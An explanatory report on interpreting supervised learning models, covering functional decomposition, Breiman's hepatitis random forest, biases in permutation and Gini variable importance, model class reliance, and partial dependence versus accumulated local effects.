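# Glass-box and black-box models in supervised learning: what an explanation must supply beyond prediction

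## What prediction leaves out, and what a glass box must show

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from examples with known answers. Each example pairs a list of input variables (features) with an output (the target). *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) divides the field into two tasks: classification, where the target is a label such as "ill" or "well", and regression, where it is a number. Both produce a function f, the model, which assigns an output f(x) to any input x, including new inputs.

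Choosing f requires a loss function, which measures how bad each prediction error is. In regression, it is usually the squared difference between the true and predicted outputs. The learning algorithm then searches a class of candidate functions, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain size, for one with the smallest average loss on the training examples. With squared loss and unlimited data, the best possible function is the conditional mean, which is the average output among all cases that share the given inputs. Real data are limited, and a flexible function can overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of the training examples as well as real patterns. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples during training and report the average loss on those examples, called the test error.

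In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use records of pupils in Portuguese schools, including grades in mathematics and Portuguese on a scale from 0 to 20. Their first model is a straight line that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade alone. It predicts 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 more for each further point in Portuguese. Its mean squared error on the test data is 16.0, or a typical error of about four points. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available attributes reduces the mean squared error to 8.9, or a typical error of about three points. Some of that gain may come from the extra inputs.

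Someone who only needs forecasts can use the network. But nobody can read it the way anyone can read the slope of the line, because a large weight may raise, lower or not change the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights. The test error alone doesn't show which attributes drive the predictions, or in which direction.

Sometimes prediction is enough. Burkart and Huber give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, a problem that engineers understand well and can describe precisely, so a system that avoids collisions well enough needs no explanation. Their contrasting example is cancer screening, where a researcher who can accurately identify high-risk patients still wants to know what causes the disease. Burkart and Huber argue that people need explanations when they care about something in a problem that they cannot write into the model.

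### Two meanings of "glass box"

*High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018) defines a black box as a function considered only as a rule that assigns an output to each input, whatever its internal structure. A glass box is a function that also provides information on which inputs matter and how the output depends on them. A model's architecture therefore doesn't determine the label by itself. A straight line that a company uses only for forecasts is a black box, and a neural network can become a glass box if someone works out and supplies the missing information.

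Much of the literature uses the term differently. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open-source software package, reserves "glassbox" for models designed to be readable, such as linear models, rule lists and generalized additive models (sums of curves, one per variable). It classes techniques for explaining an existing model as black-box methods, however much they reveal. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) keeps this usage on the grounds that a readable model's explanation is exact, while a post hoc explanation (one computed from a trained model) is approximate and may mislead.

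That is a fair worry about post hoc methods, but readability by construction also guarantees less than it seems to. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), which treats "glass box" and "white box" as synonyms, classes linear models as only "quasi-explainable" and rejects the common belief that their weights generally show what matters. For example, recording height in metres instead of centimetres makes its weight in the model a hundred times larger without changing any predictions. From here on, this report uses "glass box" in Bastian and Rabitz's sense and calls models of the other kind "readable by construction".

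### Importance, dependence and six questions

Variable importance is a number that measures how much a variable or group of variables matters to a model's output or accuracy. Variable dependence is a function, usually drawn as a curve or surface, that shows how the output changes with one variable or a small group of variables.

Both notions need to be more precise. "Matters" can mean a variable's share of the variance in the output, or it can mean the rise in error when someone shuffles the variable's values among the cases (permutation importance), and these measures may rank the variables differently. A dependence curve requires a decision about what the other inputs do while one of them changes. For the school network, Freiesleben and colleagues averaged the predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade. The resulting curve suggests a strong dependence only for grades between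 8 and 17, which a single slope of 0.77 cannot show. Few pupils have grades outside that range, and the confidence bands there are wide.

Bastian and Rabitz attach an importance S and a dependence function to every group of variables, including groups of one. By addition they get two more numbers. The total importance of a variable is the sum of S over all the groups that contain it, and its relative importance is that total divided by the sum of everyone's totals. Six questions follow:

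1. Which variables are important overall?
2. How important is each relative to the rest?
3. Which are important individually?
4. Which take part in interactions, that is, in joint effects that no sum of separate effects can reproduce?
5. How does the output depend on the important variables and interactions?
6. Would a reduced version do, made only of functions of a few variables at a time?

"Important" here means above a threshold, and the analyst has to pick the threshold. Nothing in the mathematics supplies one.

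### The functional decomposition

What remains is a recipe for the importances and the dependence functions. Bastian and Rabitz take theirs from the functional decomposition, which also goes by the names functional ANOVA, Hoeffding decomposition and high dimensional model representation (HDMR). It writes a model of n variables as a constant, plus functions of single variables, plus functions of pairs, and so on up to a function of all n:

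f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

A function of one variable is called a main effect, a function of two or more is called an interaction, and the number of variables in a function is its order.

Any model has many such expansions, because we can always move part of a pair function into the main effects and back. When the inputs are independent, a simple recursion picks out one expansion, and recent work such as *GRANITE* (2026) still builds on it. The recursion starts with f₀, the mean output. A variable's main effect is the model's average over all the other variables, with that variable held fixed, minus f₀. A pair's effect is the average over the rest with both variables held fixed, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Triples work the same way, with their pair effects subtracted as well, so each group's part contains only what smaller groups can't account for.

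Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, at LMU Munich, note that every part built this way averages to zero over any one of its own variables. For any two different parts, at least one variable belongs to one and not the other. If we average the product of the two parts over that variable first, the part without it stays constant and the part with it averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. The parts are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of the model is the sum of the variances of its parts. The importance S of a group is its part's share of the total variance, and the shares add up to 1.

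The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), has mean 0. Averaging f over x₂ with x₁ held fixed leaves x₁, because the other two terms average to zero. The main effect of x₁ is therefore x₁ itself, and by symmetry the main effect of x₂ is x₂. Subtracting both from f leaves the interaction, x₁x₂. Each main effect has variance 1, and so does the interaction, because the mean of x₁²x₂² is 1 × 1. The two main effects and the interaction therefore each account for one third of the total variance of 3.

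All six questions now have answers. Each variable alone accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third, so each variable has a total importance of two thirds. (The totals add up to four thirds because the interaction is counted once for each variable.) The relative importance of each variable is one half. The dependence is a straight line for each variable alone and a saddle-shaped surface for the interaction. A reduced version with main effects only would lose a third of the variance, which is too much for most purposes.

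The decomposition has matched the three terms of the formula so far only because both inputs have mean 0. If they instead have mean 1, and z₁ and z₂ are their deviations from it, the same function becomes 3 + 2z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂. The variances of the parts are now 4, 4 and 1, so each main effect takes four ninths and the interaction falls from a third to a ninth. Importance in this sense therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the model. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) states more generally that the parts are unique only once a reference distribution is fixed. Bastian and Rabitz study this same function with a constant added, and report that the two main effects together account for two thirds at zero correlation. That is correct for inputs with mean 0, but their table's caption gives the means as 1, for which the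 share would be eight ninths.

This depends on the inputs being independent. If they are correlated, the recursion no longer gives the right parts, and the variances of the parts no longer add up to the total variance.

Each variable is either in a group or out of it, so n variables give 2ⁿ groups and the same number of parts, counting the constant. Two variables give 4 parts, ten give 1,024, twenty give more than a million, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The full set of importances is as large as the full set of dependence functions.

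Bastian and Rabitz avoid this problem by assuming that the high-order parts are zero or negligible in many systems with numerous inputs, especially physical ones, so the descriptions of these systems grow far more slowly. They say that parts of at most three variables suffice in most applications. For a hundred inputs, stopping at pairs leaves 5,051 parts and stopping at triples leaves 166,751. A computer can handle either number, but both leave too many curves for a person to look at, unless most of those parts also turn out to be negligible.

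As further support, Bastian and Rabitz cite Kolmogorov's theorem that any continuous function on the unit cube is exactly a finite sum of one-variable functions, each applied to a sum of further one-variable functions of the inputs. The theorem is of limited help here because these functions are very rough, as they concede, which limits their use in approximation. Each outer function also takes in a mixture of all the inputs, so none of them shows the effect of any single variable. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. Across the datasets and types of model they tried, main effects and pairwise interactions were often enough to capture most of the variance in a model's output.

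Ferrere and colleagues also see the decomposition as common to the two traditions that use the term "glass box" so differently. A generalized additive model is restricted to main effects from the start. Several post hoc methods extract main effects and interactions from a model trained without that restriction.

### The model and the process behind the data

Importances and curves for f, even flawless ones, describe f and may not describe pupils, patients or houses. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) is the classic treatment of this distinction. In explanatory modelling, as Shmueli defines it, a researcher starts from a causal theory, finds measurable stand-ins for its concepts, and fits a function that should match the theoretical relationship as closely as possible. In predictive modelling, the function is a tool for forecasting new cases. It only needs to capture associations,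 its form can be derived from the data, and it need not be interpretable.

The expected squared error on a new case is the sum of the noise in the output, the squared bias (the error from a misspecified model) and the estimation variance (the error from having only a sample). Someone testing a theory mainly wants low bias, while a forecaster wants a low total and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

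Shmueli's appendix shows that when an output depends linearly on two variables, with some noise, a model that leaves out the second variable can forecast better than the correct model because it has one fewer coefficient to estimate. This tends to happen when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the two variables are highly correlated, or the second variable's true effect is small. The second variable contributes exactly zero to the variance explained by the smaller model. That figure describes the model correctly but is false of the process that produced the data, where the second variable does affect the output.

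In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, a team from AT&T's research lab tried adding attributes of the films, such as actors and directors. The team concluded that these carried a significant signal about users' behaviour but could not improve the accuracy of its well-tuned models. Knowing which films a person had chosen to rate, whatever the rating, did improve accuracy. These results don't establish that viewers are indifferent to who is in a film.

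Shmueli treats explanation and prediction as two dimensions rather than opposite ends of a scale, so a model has some amount of each. For example, navigators kept using Ptolemaic astronomy long after its theory was refuted.

Freiesleben and colleagues object to drawing the line too sharply. They separate a model audit, which examines the model for its own sake, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world. They argue that scientific inference is legitimate provided that the best possible predictor could help answer the question. A trained model close to that predictor then gives an approximate answer, and one can put error bars on it. In the school example, most of the uncertainty came from the model itself and little from the averaging. This approach seems sound but limited, because without further assumptions it yields only associations, and Shmueli's explanatory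 modeller is looking for causes.

Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on why a person wants it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model, including its quirks, because that model made the decision. The biologist wants to know which genes determine the response to a drug and has no interest in the particular model, because many others might have fitted the data equally well.

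Bastian and Rabitz's central claim, which is about the model, is that importance and dependence together are "necessary and sufficient" for interpreting a model's outputs in terms of its inputs. They offer no separate proof, and they use the phrase more as a definition of interpretation. Sufficiency is trivial in one sense, because the parts add up to f and a complete set of dependence functions therefore leaves nothing out. But no one can use a complete set when there are a hundred inputs. For the claim to be useful there, a short list of parts must be enough for a person to do something, such as catch a mistake in the model or contest a refusal. Necessity is the stronger claim. It would be false if people could interpret a model well without either diagnostic, for instance by reading a short list of rules from top to bottom.

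## Hepatitis survival: asking an accurate black box which variables matter

We can still experiment on a model that is too complicated to read. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, argued for finding the model that predicts best, however opaque, and then probing it for the variables that matter. The two cultures are two ways of analysing data. Most statisticians (98%, by his estimate) assumed a simple formula for the process behind the data and estimated its coefficients. A small minority treated the process as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on new cases.

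Breiman's leading example is a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Each record has 19 variables, which he refers to only by number.

### Two models of the same patients

Breiman began with logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, in this case of death. Its average test error, over 100 runs that each held back a random tenth of the patients, was 17.4%. That is only 3.2 percentage points lower than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives, which is wrong for the 32 patients who died.

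The usual way to find the important variables in a logistic regression is to divide each weight by its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the weight is, and look for the largest results. By this standard, variables 7 and 11 matter most. But when Breiman refitted the model with only those two, the error rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone.

He then tried a random forest, a method he had developed. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their variables. A random forest consists of many trees, each grown from a bootstrap sample (here, 155 random draws with replacement from the 155 patients). For each question, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen variables. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees. Its error was 12.3%, and its most important variables were 12 and 17.

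| Model | Variables used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% |

A forest using both variables 12 and 17 did no better than a forest using only one of them. Breiman concluded that either variable alone provides virtually all of the predictive capability, which slightly overstates the result. The full forest improves on the 20.6% baseline by 8.3 percentage points, while a forest using one of these variables improves on it by 6.3, about three quarters as much.

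The sample is also small, with 155 patients, so each of these error rates has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. Comparing two models on the same patients can be more precise, but the forest misclassified only about eight fewer patients than logistic regression.

### Shuffling one variable at a time

Breiman measured importance in the forest by permutation, as follows:

1. For each tree, take the "out-of-bag" patients, meaning those that its bootstrap sample happened to miss (about 37% of them).
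2. Run these patients through the tree and count the errors.
3. Shuffle the values of one variable among these patients, leaving their other variables and their outcomes alone.
4. Run them through the same tree again and count the errors.
5. Average the rise in error over all the trees, and repeat the procedure for each variable.

The same idea works for any model with a set of test cases. Suppose that a model predicts death whenever a variable *a* is 4 or more, and we test it on six patients:

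| Patient | *a* | Outcome | Prediction | Shuffled *a* | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | lived | lived | 5 | died |
| 2 | 2 | lived | lived | 2 | lived |
| 3 | 3 | died | lived | 4 | died |
| 4 | 4 | died | died | 1 | lived |
| 5 | 5 | died | died | 6 | died |
| 6 | 6 | died | died | 3 | lived |

The model gets one patient wrong before the shuffle (patient 3) and three wrong after it (patients 1, 4 and 6). The error rises from one sixth to one half, so the importance of *a* is one third. Another shuffle could give a different figure, which is why analysts average over many shuffles. A variable that the model does not use has an importance of exactly zero, even if that variable predicts death perfectly.

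The method takes little compute because it doesn't require training a second model. It is still in use, and *ShadowVIMP* (2026) bases a variable-selection procedure on it.

Breiman also plotted variables 12 and 17 against the forest's estimated probability of death and found two similar, nearly straight lines. Having an importance and a curve for each variable starts to make the forest a glass box in Bastian and Rabitz's sense, although nobody can read its trees. But the other variables also change from patient to patient along each line, so the curve for 12 includes whatever 17 contributes.

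### Accurate information or an understood process

Conclusions drawn from a model apply to the process behind the data only to the extent that the model imitates that process. Breiman considered the standard checks of fit a weak test of this. In a simulated problem with seven variables, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Predictions on new cases are a more direct test, so a model that predicts better deserves more trust about which variables matter. Breiman wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." Doctors who prefer logistic regression because they can interpret it would here get a model that is easy to understand but barely more accurate than predicting that every patient survives.

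In one of the replies the journal printed, David Cox, who had introduced the standard model for survival times, accepted that a purely empirical black box can be the better choice for tasks such as short-term economic forecasting. But he argued that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%, and that these become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He wanted a model to connect with background knowledge and have parameters with a clear meaning, and he did not regard fit as the main basis for choosing one. He also suspected that poor data and study design limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does.

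Brad Efron, who had worked on the same hepatitis data, replied that prediction by itself is only occasionally enough. Peter Gregory, the Stanford doctor behind the original study, had also wanted to understand the medical basis of the disease. Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers can easily choose favourable examples and put less effort into tuning the old method. He also asked in what sense variable 12, 17 or 19 is "important".

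In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about predictions under changed conditions. He told Efron that the more accurate a model is, the more we can trust the variables it ranks as important. But he conceded that variable importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition and said the problem needed research.

The hepatitis figures support a modest version of Breiman's claim: a model that hardly beats the baseline is a poor guide to which variables matter. Without the error rates, nobody would have known to distrust variables 7 and 11. Logistic regression more likely failed because it had to estimate 19 weights from so few patients than because of its simple form. With variable 12 alone, its error was 15.7%, which is lower than with all 19 variables and amounts to only about two more misclassified patients than the one-variable forest.

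Breiman's own paper also raises a problem for the stronger claim that we can use accuracy to decide which explanation to believe. He noted that many different models often have about the same error, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the best fit. Each gives a different list of important variables, and we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

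### Two variables that stand in for each other

Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and either can replace the other as a predictor. This correlation had already affected an earlier analysis, in which Gregory concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were important. Efron and Persi Diaconis then ran a similar selection procedure on 500 bootstrap samples of the patients, and none of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples. They concluded that nobody should take the original list too seriously.

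Breiman had another explanation. Once a model includes either variable 12 or variable 17, the other adds nothing, so the appearances are split between them. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten samples that Diaconis and Efron had printed. Efron replied that, across all the samples, one or the other appeared in 60%, while variable 19 alone appeared in 59%. The two variables do substitute for each other, but by this measure the pair is hardly more important than variable 19.

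If we shuffle variable 12, the trees that use it make mistakes, so its permutation importance is high. If we delete it and grow a new forest, the new trees can use variable 17 instead, and little changes. Breiman knew about this problem with deletion and thought it an advantage of his measure that it detects both variables. It does detect both, in the sense that it shows which variables this forest uses. But a high permutation importance would mislead a hospital deciding whether it can stop measuring variable 12.

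Shared information can also lower a variable's measured importance. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) points out that a variable may look unimportant because the model can reach the same prediction from other combinations of variables.

### Variables with a head start

Some variables score highly for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases with one continuous variable and four categorical variables with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In their first simulation, none of the five was related to the outcome. Gini importance, a common alternative to permutation importance, adds up how much each variable's questions improve the separation of the classes as the trees grow. It strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories.

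This happens because variables with many categories offer more ways to split the data. Two categories can be divided into two groups in only one way, four categories in 7 ways, and twenty in 524,287. The algorithm keeps the best division, and the best of half a million is likely to look good by luck. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, have since developed a fast correction.

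Permutation importance has a subtler version of the problem. Over 1,000 simulations, its average was close to zero for all five useless variables, as it should be, but it varied much more for those with many categories. A useless variable could therefore rank first in any one analysis. In a second simulation, Strobl and colleagues made the two-category variable informative, with a 40% chance of a positive outcome in one category and 60% in the other. The standard forest ranked it first in only 41% of runs, compared with 73% for a forest that chose questions more fairly and was grown from subsamples drawn without replacement.

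Random forests also favor correlated variables when choosing splits. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of twelve variables plus noise. The first four had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0 and correlations of 0.9 with one another. The next four had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were independent. When the algorithm had several variables to choose from, it picked the fourth for a tree's first split more often than the fifth, even though the fourth has no effect of its own and the fifth has a weight of −5.

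This happens because a tree's first question depends only on how strongly each variable is associated with the outcome on its own. All the variables have variance 1, so the fourth has a covariance with the outcome of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, through the three variables it is correlated with. The fifth variable's covariance with the outcome is only 5 in absolute value. Later questions in the same tree reduce this advantage but do not remove it.

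Shuffling adds to the problem because it breaks the variable's link with the other inputs as well as with the outcome. Strobl and colleagues proposed shuffling only among cases with similar values of the correlated variables, using the forest's divisions of the data to form the groups. The resulting conditional importance measures what a variable adds once we know the others.

In their example, hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who were equally ill to begin with. Complication rates are therefore important by the ordinary measure but not by the conditional one.

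In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) argue that whether the extra importance of correlated variables is a fault depends on the application. For example, a geneticist searching for the variant that causes a disease may welcome high scores for its neighbours on the chromosome, because they show where to look.

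### Impossible patients

Another objection is that shuffling creates cases unlike any in the training data. If the data include sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. The model's predictions for such cases are guesses. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that these guesses explain much of the inflated importance of correlated variables.

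They show this with two variables that have a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that equals the first variable plus a little noise. When the two variables are plotted against each other, the training cases lie along a diagonal, with almost none in the corners where one variable is high and the other low. Along the diagonal, the forest correctly ignores the second variable. In the corners, each tree uses an average of training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, so the forest's prediction depends on both variables. Shuffling the second variable moves many cases into the corners, which changes their predictions and gives the variable a positive importance even though it has no effect on the outcome.

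Hooker and Mentch also simulated ten variables with known weights, two of them correlated at 0.9. In forests and neural networks, the correlated pair, each with a weight of 1, ranked above three independent variables with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order, because a straight line continues in the same direction where there are no data. The misranking therefore requires both correlated variables and a flexible model, a common combination.

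In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example. They predicted house values in Boston with a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables. When they shuffled the variable for land zoned for large lots, the squared error rose by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model did far worse than guessing the average value for every house. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible combinations, the increase fell to about 0.7, and the variable was no longer the most important.

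Their random forest for the same houses was much less affected. A forest's prediction is always an average of outcomes in the training data, so it can't fall outside their range. That offers some reassurance about the size of the hepatitis forest's errors, but not about its ranking of the variables. Hooker and Mentch's forests also stayed within the range of their data and still got the ranking wrong. In *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), a look back at Breiman's essay after twenty years, Hooker and Mentch repeat their advice not to use his measure.

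### Refitting without the variable

One remedy is to delete the variable, train a new model and see how much the error rises. The new model only has to predict real cases, so the test includes no impossible ones, such as pregnant men. This method requires another round of training for every variable.

Hooker and Mentch compared refitting with ordinary permutation on hourly records from a bicycle-sharing scheme. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and kept the original forest. It looked quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, which makes the variable useless much as deleting it does. The public dataset also includes a "feels-like" temperature, which the new forest probably used instead.

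This effect is complete when two variables are exact duplicates. Suppose x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, x₂ is a copy of it, and the outcome is 3x₁ plus independent noise with variance 1. The best possible squared error is 1. If we delete x₁ and refit the model, x₂ gets a weight of 3 and the error is still 1, so the importance of x₁ is zero. The same is true of x₂. But discarding both variables because each has zero importance would remove all the predictive information and raise the error to 10.

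Even when variables aren't exact duplicates, a variable's importance shrinks as the others predict more of it. In a linear model, deleting a variable raises the squared error by its squared weight times the variance of the part of it that the others cannot predict. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of variables together, because their joint importance can't be worked out from their individual importances. For the hepatitis data, that would mean fitting a forest with variables 12 and 17 both removed, which Breiman's example doesn't include.

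Permutation has the opposite problem with duplicates. Any two weights that add up to 3 give the same predictions for every real case, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Shuffling x₁ replaces it with an unrelated value, and if its weight is b, the squared error rises by 2b². The importances therefore depend entirely on how the training happened to divide the weight:

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Error on real cases | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
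|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 and −7 | 1 | 200 | 98 |

### All the models that predict about equally well

If equally good models disagree this much, it makes sense to report the whole range. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) does this with a measure called model class reliance.

They first define a single model's reliance on a variable as its expected loss after shuffling the variable divided by its expected loss before. A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. In the example with six patients, the error went from one sixth to one half, a reliance of 3 on that shuffle. They then choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The "Rashomon set" contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference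 model's. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance on the variable within this set.

If even the highest value is low, no good model in the class relies much on the variable, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every good model in the class depends on it. For the duplicates, with weights that may not be negative and no tolerance for extra error, the reliance on x₁ runs from 1 to 19. This range is more informative than any single row of the table because it shows that a good model may not use x₁ at all or may depend on it completely. Refitting compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one uses the variable, so Fisher and colleagues call its result "algorithm reliance".

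We can work out part of the range for hepatitis from Breiman's figures. The forest that uses only variable 12 is two points less accurate than the full forest, and its reliance on variable 17 is exactly 1 because it doesn't contain 17. The same is true of the forest that uses only 17, with the variables swapped. If we accept two extra points of error and take those error rates at face value, the range for each variable extends down to 1, so neither is indispensable, although both have high importance in the full forest.

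The range depends on the analyst's choice of model class and tolerance, and wider choices give wider ranges. If the duplicates may have any weights, the reliance on x₁ has no upper limit, because pairs such as 10 and −7 qualify. Those weights look absurd only for cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data, so the range has the same problem with impossible cases as the shuffle. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that measures only the information a variable doesn't share with the others. They could compute the range for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but left neural networks as an open problem.

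Work by Borgonovo and colleagues (2026) suggests that models still disagree about which variables matter even with better shuffling. On the Boston housing data, their neural network relied most on highway access and the property tax rate, while their random forest relied most on the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms. The two models were similarly accurate, explaining 85% and 80% of the variance on test data, and extrapolation had little effect on the forest's ranking.

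Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can shuffle its inputs. They trained a flexible class of models to reproduce its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, and calculated how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation in the class relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS itself, which outsiders can't check.

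## Two correlated variables: three answers to one question

Nobody knows the true relationship between the hepatitis variables and survival, so nobody can say which of the competing importances was right. Bastian and Rabitz's example avoids that problem because the model is a short formula:

f = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

Both inputs are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. When ρ = 0, every method here gives a straight line with slope 1 for the dependence of f on x₁. When ρ is not 0, three ways of averaging over x₂ give three different curves, and the decomposition for correlated inputs gives a fourth.

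Since x₁ and x₂ are correlated normal variables, among cases with the same x₁ the mean of x₂ is ρx₁ and the mean of x₂² is ρ²x₁² + 1 − ρ². Over all cases, the mean of x₁x₂ is ρ, so the mean of f is 1 + ρ. We centre each curve below by subtracting its own average, so that it varies around zero.

### Three ways to average over the other variable

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, sets x₁ to the same value in every case, leaves x₂ as it was, and averages the outputs. Since x₂ averages zero over the whole population, the result is 1 + x₁, or x₁ after centring, whatever the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The curve shows what the average output would be if every case had a given value of x₁ and nothing else changed.

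A conditional average uses only the cases that already have the chosen value of x₁. Among those cases x₂ averages ρx₁, so the result is 1 + x₁ + ρx₁ + ρx₁². After centring, this is (1 + ρ)x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1). This is the output we should expect, relative to the overall average, if x₁ is all we know about a case. The curve for the Portuguese school grades was also a conditional average. It's a good forecast, but it mixes the effect of x₁ with the effects of the variables correlated with x₁. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compare this to omitted variable bias, in which the effect of a relevant variable left out of a regression is attributed to the variables that remain.

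They propose a third curve, accumulated local effects, which an analyst computes as follows:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into narrow intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the output with x₁ at the upper edge and again with x₁ at the lower edge, keeping the case's own x₂, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and centre the resulting curve.

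Suppose ρ = 0.5 and take the interval from 1 to 1.1. Moving x₁ across it raises f by 0.1 × (1 + x₂). The cases in the interval have an average x₂ of about 0.525, so the curve rises by about 0.1525. As the intervals shrink, the slope at x₁ becomes 1 + ρx₁, and the centred curve is x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1). (An early version of the paper omitted the factor of ½.) The curve adds up the output's responses to small changes in x₁, each averaged over the cases where x₁ has about that value. Any part of the output that depends on x₂ alone cancels in step 2.

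Accumulated local effects also avoid impossible cases, because x₁ never moves beyond the edges of its interval. This makes no difference for f, a formula that gives the right value everywhere, but it can matter a great deal for a trained model. Apley and Zhu generated 200 cases close to the line x₂ = x₁, set the output to exactly x₁ + x₂², and grew a decision tree with 100 end points. Partial dependence was much too high at small values of x₁, because it averaged in the tree's predictions for cases with a small x₁ and a large x₂, which the data did not contain. Conditional averages gave nearly the same curve for both variables. Accumulated local effects came close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

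They then added noise and trained neural networks on fresh datasets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, yet many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The accumulated local effects were close to the true effects on all 50 datasets.

Accumulated local effects are also faster to compute than partial dependence. Each curve needs two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one prediction per case for every value on the horizontal axis. For pairs of variables in a bicycle-sharing model, with 100 intervals for each variable, partial dependence took about eight minutes and accumulated local effects took less than a second.

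### The decomposition for correlated inputs

The recursion for independent inputs would use the conditional average as the main effect of x₁. When the inputs are correlated, these main effects overlap, and the leftover interaction still contains some of what single variables can explain.

Hierarchical orthogonality fixes this by requiring each part to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own variables. The interaction f₁₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. Ferrere and colleagues trace the rule to 1994 work by Stone, which Huang made explicit in 1998. In 2007, Hooker restated the rule as an optimisation problem in which the parts must obey it while reproducing the model as closely as possible.

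For f, we can find the parts by hand. The term x₁x₂ breaks the rule, because it averages ρx₁² among cases with the same x₁. Suppose we subtract its mean, ρ, and the same multiple *a* of a centred square for each variable:

f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − ρ − a(x₁² − 1) − a(x₂² − 1)

Among cases with the same x₁, this averages (ρ − a − aρ²)(x₁² − 1). The average is zero for every x₁ if a = ρ/(1 + ρ²), and by symmetry the same choice works for x₂. A part that averages zero at every value of x₁ is uncorrelated with every function of x₁, so the rule holds. The squares we removed from the interaction go to the main effects, so the main effect of x₁ becomes x₁ + [ρ/(1 + ρ²)](x₁² − 1).

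For example, if ρ = 0.5, then a = 0.4. Among cases with x₁ = 2, x₂ averages 1 and x₂² averages 1.75, so the interaction averages 2 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.

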